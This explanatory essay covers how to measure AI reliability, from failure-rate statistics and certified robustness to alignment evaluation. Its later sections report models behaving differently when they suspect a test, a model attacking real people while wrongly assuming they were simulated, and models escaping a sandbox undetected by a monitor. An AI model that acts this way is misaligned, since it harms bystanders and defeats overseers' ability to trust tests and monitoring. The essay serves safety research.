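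The index tests commercial models through their makers' own services, and open models without outside classifiers, which an attacker could remove. This reflects what a malicious user would encounter better than testing the model alone. For now, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it excludes the requests that safeguards handle worst, such as those for code that either a security engineer or a criminal might want. It also leaves more sophisticated attacks to later versions.

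## How could anyone show that a system is reliable enough?

Leaderboards can show which systems resist attack best. But before using a system where one failure could be catastrophic, people also need to know how often it will fail, and such failures may be too rare to appear in a test of any practical size.

### Passing every test

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without failing. If its failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

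(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Seeing no failures in 3,000 trials therefore shows only that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about one in 630.

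Other industries demand much lower failure rates. Aviation regulators expect designers to keep catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems below about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without one, or 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for more than 340 years. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving car would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse.

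Aircraft engineers get around this by measuring how often parts fail and calculating how often a part and its backup would fail at the same time. Two independent parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is much less trustworthy for AI systems, because their layers of defence often share weaknesses.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real inputs are of a kind missing from the test, and the system fails on a tenth of those. It will then fail on about one real input in 1,000, even if it has passed a billion trials. The limit also doesn't hold when an attacker chooses the inputs.

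Language models are also harder to test because they usually choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five open models 313 harmful questions without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Rewording a question, with no attempt to trick the model, could also change the chance of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. A test that draws one answer per question is therefore weak evidence of how safely a model will answer even those same questions.

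### Forecasting failures from near misses

A count of failures doesn't measure how close the model came to failing on the other inputs. Jones and colleagues use this information to forecast rare failures. For each test query, they estimate the chance that the model will give a harmful answer, even if it has never given one. In most of their experiments, they calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer.

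They then look at how the risk of the worst query grows with the number of queries. Write that risk as 10^(−m), so that m is 6 for a chance of one in a million. Jones and colleagues found that m tends to shrink as a power of the number of queries n:

m = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test queries. They justify this form with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

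Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then m has fallen from 6 to 4, so it loses a third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast continues as follows.

| Number of queries | m | Chance that the riskiest query gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
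| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful answers, but could still predict trouble at a million.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, but the average error across all their tests of this kind was about a factor of 50. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

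These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from a few thousand test queries to billions in use is closer to a millionfold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but didn't test this. They also assumed that real queries come from the same source as the test queries, and left out attackers who adapt. The forecasts therefore address the problem of scale in ordinary testing, but not changed inputs or deliberate attacks.

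The method needs good estimates of very small chances, which take many samples to get directly. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They adjust a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, draw answers from this altered model, and correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time, while the original gives it 0.01% of the time. Each appearance then counts as only a thousandth of a harmful answer. In 500 samples, it would appear about 50 times, which gives the right estimate:

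(50 × 0.001) / 500 = 0.01%.

The original model would probably not have given the answer even once in 500 samples. In Angell and colleagues' experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

Importance sampling also works for rare inputs, though less reliably. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often random text would make a particular token a model's top choice. The researchers had measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion random inputs, and chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, usually too few for random sampling to find a single case. The importance sampling methods, which searched for inputs that triggered the token, did best. A method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity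 on ordinary inputs to extreme values did worse, but still better than random sampling.

A search that finds no triggering input gives an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this happened often with the rarest tokens. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method approaches a rare event in stages, much as nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, lead to a one-in-a-billion event. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered.

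For safety, an estimate of zero is the worst of these mistakes, because it looks like evidence that the failure can't happen. It is avoidable in principle, because the chance of a failure can sometimes be estimated without finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the chance of that output is easy to calculate because the outputs behave like random numbers. Similar reasoning about language models might reveal dangers that no search can find. But both studies so far cover only single tokens in models with one to four layers, whereas a catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions by a much larger model.

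### An early attempt at high-stakes reliability

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to train a system that would almost never make one kind of mistake. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model continue short stories and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. The fictional injuries were a harmless stand-in for catastrophic actions.

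The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts. In three further rounds, they added about 19,000 examples meant to fool it. People wrote the first round's examples by hand, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, paraphrased those examples for the second round. For the third, people used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

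The final classifier blocked any continuation that it scored above about 0.2% for injury. This threshold also blocked about a quarter of harmless excerpts, but story quality hardly suffered because the language model could generate another continuation. The same caution would reduce performance more in a system that had to act on its first attempt.

Adversarial training at least doubled the time people took to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures also tended to be less blatant. However, the original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in ordinary test data. That is too few misses for the test to have detected even a large improvement, and it is compatible with a true miss rate as high as one in 390.

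Measuring how much effort an attack took therefore revealed progress that ordinary testing couldn't. But a system that one person can break in 26 minutes is still very far from reliable enough for high-stakes use.

### Guarantees from noise

A certificate is stronger evidence because it covers every possible attack within a stated limit. Randomized smoothing is the main way to get one for large image classifiers. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and gives the most common answer.

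Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value, p_A a lower limit on the chance that a noisy copy gets the leading answer, and p_B an upper limit on the chance that it gets the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer can't change as long as the attacker moves the picture by less than

R = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

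where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function and the distance is an ℓ2 distance, both described earlier.

The proof is based on the classifier that an attacker could exploit most easily, which has flat boundaries. For this classifier, moving the picture a distance r straight towards the runner-up lowers the probit of the leading answer's probability by r/s and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The two probits become equal when r reaches R, so no smaller change can alter the result.

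For s = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two probits are 2.326 and −2.326, so

R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

If colour values run from 0 to 1, the attacker could change one of them from fully off to fully on and stay within this limit. But if the attacker spread the change evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet picture, each could change by only about 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

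Using more compute on each picture increases the radius only slowly. The system has to estimate p_A from a sample of noisy copies, so the rule of three applies here too. If all n copies get the same answer, p_A is at least 1 − 3/n with 95% confidence. With s still at 0.5, the certificates would be as follows.

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower limit on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
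| 300 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 3,000 | 0.999 | 1.55 |
| 30,000 | 0.9999 | 1.86 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.999999 | 2.38 |

Using ten thousand times as many copies only doubles the radius. Doubling the noise would also double the radius if the classifier still gave the same answers, but noisier pictures are harder to classify.

Better models have helped more. Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. By 2022, a defence called DensePure had raised this to 77.8%, according to FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Before classifying each noisy copy, DensePure cleans it up with a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from pictures. At a radius of 1.5, its score fell to 54.6%, even though people can't see changes that small. (The FAR.AI article gives the two radii as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255, apparently by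 mistake.) DensePure also got only 84% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 91% for the best ordinary classifier at the time.

A certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. A system shown an unfamiliar kind of object can give the same wrong answer for nearly every noisy copy, and that answer will then have a large certified radius. The guarantee also covers only small changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that standard noise protects equally in every direction, and that other kinds of noise can protect regions of other shapes. But rotating a picture slightly can move it much further than any distance in the table, even though a person would still recognise it. For jailbreaks, there is no obvious distance to certify.

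### Models that recognise tests

Testers usually assume that a system will behave in use as it did in the test. That is reasonable for an image classifier, but a language model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

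A model can consider this possibility and still behave as it normally would. But if a cautious tester counted only the other 4% of trials as evidence about real use, 3,000 trials without a failure would shrink to 120. The rule of three would then put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in 40 instead of one in 1,000. Running more trials of the same kind would help little if the model also recognised those as tests.

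Anthropic looked for signs of evaluation awareness inside the model, including awareness the model hadn't put into words. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this awareness seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Without that information, nobody can tell how much to adjust the test results.

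A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it thinks nothing is real. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves less trust, because the model could be behaving well only because of that suspicion.

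Developers can also monitor systems in use, which avoids having to predict their behaviour from tests, but monitoring is getting harder too. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AISI findings, describes an experiment in which models tried to leave a restricted computing environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model's safeguards were off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of all runs in which it refused to try. The monitor also caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

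Since no single kind of evidence is enough, developers combine several in a structured argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in numbered steps that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that other safeguards would probably limit the harm. The evidence for the claim about misalignment includes experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. Such an argument can cover dangers that no test can measure directly, but its conclusion is a judgement rather than a measured failure rate. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes.

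### Does safety depend on robust models?

All these methods try to show that failures are rare, but rarity may matter less if people can correct failures in time. In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than developers take to collect new data and retrain the system.

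In such a situation, distribution shift is only a temporary problem. The system may do badly when its inputs change, but developers retrain it on the new inputs and it recovers. Christiano's target is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, within a constant multiple of

ρ · k · √T,

where ρ is the most that one bad decision can cost, k is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions.

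Suppose a decision can cost at most $1, k is 100 and the constant is 1. The formula then allows a loss of up to $100,000 over a million decisions, or 10 cents per decision, and up to $1 million over 100 million decisions, or 1 cent per decision. But if a single decision could cost a billion dollars, the formula would allow losses so large that meeting the target would not show that the system is reliable.

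The mathematics behind this target applies to a simpler learning problem than training a neural network, though Christiano expects something similar to hold in practice. He divides alignment into the low-stakes problem and the separate problem of handling catastrophes, and expects robustness to matter for the second. For a clearly low-stakes system, such as a spam filter, the owner mainly needs to show that mistakes do little harm and that retraining is quick, which is far easier than proving a failure rate of one in a billion.

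Even low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster if people can't judge them, because retraining helps only if the feedback is right. Christiano describes a world where every large change takes thousands of small steps, and things slowly get worse because nobody understands what the AI is doing.

FAR.AI's article questions whether the feedback will be right. Many plans for aligning an advanced AI system use a second "helper" system to train or check it. For example, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the main system is then trained to score highly with it. This training is in effect an unintended attack on the helper, because it searches for whatever the reward model rates highly, including its mistakes. FAR.AI notes that reward models for language models still give high scores to some gibberish, so developers have to limit how much training can change the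 main system.

FAR.AI worries more about weaknesses in the helper than in the main system. It thinks an aligned system that outsiders can exploit wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could repair itself. But a main system trained with an exploitable helper might never become aligned. Retraining can't correct this if the same helper provides the feedback and people can't spot its mistakes.

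The article also estimates when robustness will be solved, meaning that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It gives a 20% chance that this happens before AI transforms the world, 45% afterwards and 35% never. These are subjective guesses from 2023, before the recent gains from adversarial training on large language models. As a reason for hope, the article cites cryptography, where code-breakers kept up with code-makers for decades until ciphers appeared that have withstood every practical attack since.

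FAR.AI favours alignment methods that would still work with vulnerable helpers. Some methods do this by putting less pressure on the helper. Training a system to imitate people gives it little incentive to exploit the helper, because it is rewarded only for matching their behaviour. However, FAR.AI expects this approach to reach only about human ability. Using a helper only to inspect the finished system is also safer than using it for training. But if the system fails the inspection and its developers keep adjusting the training until it passes, they may select a system that fools the helper.
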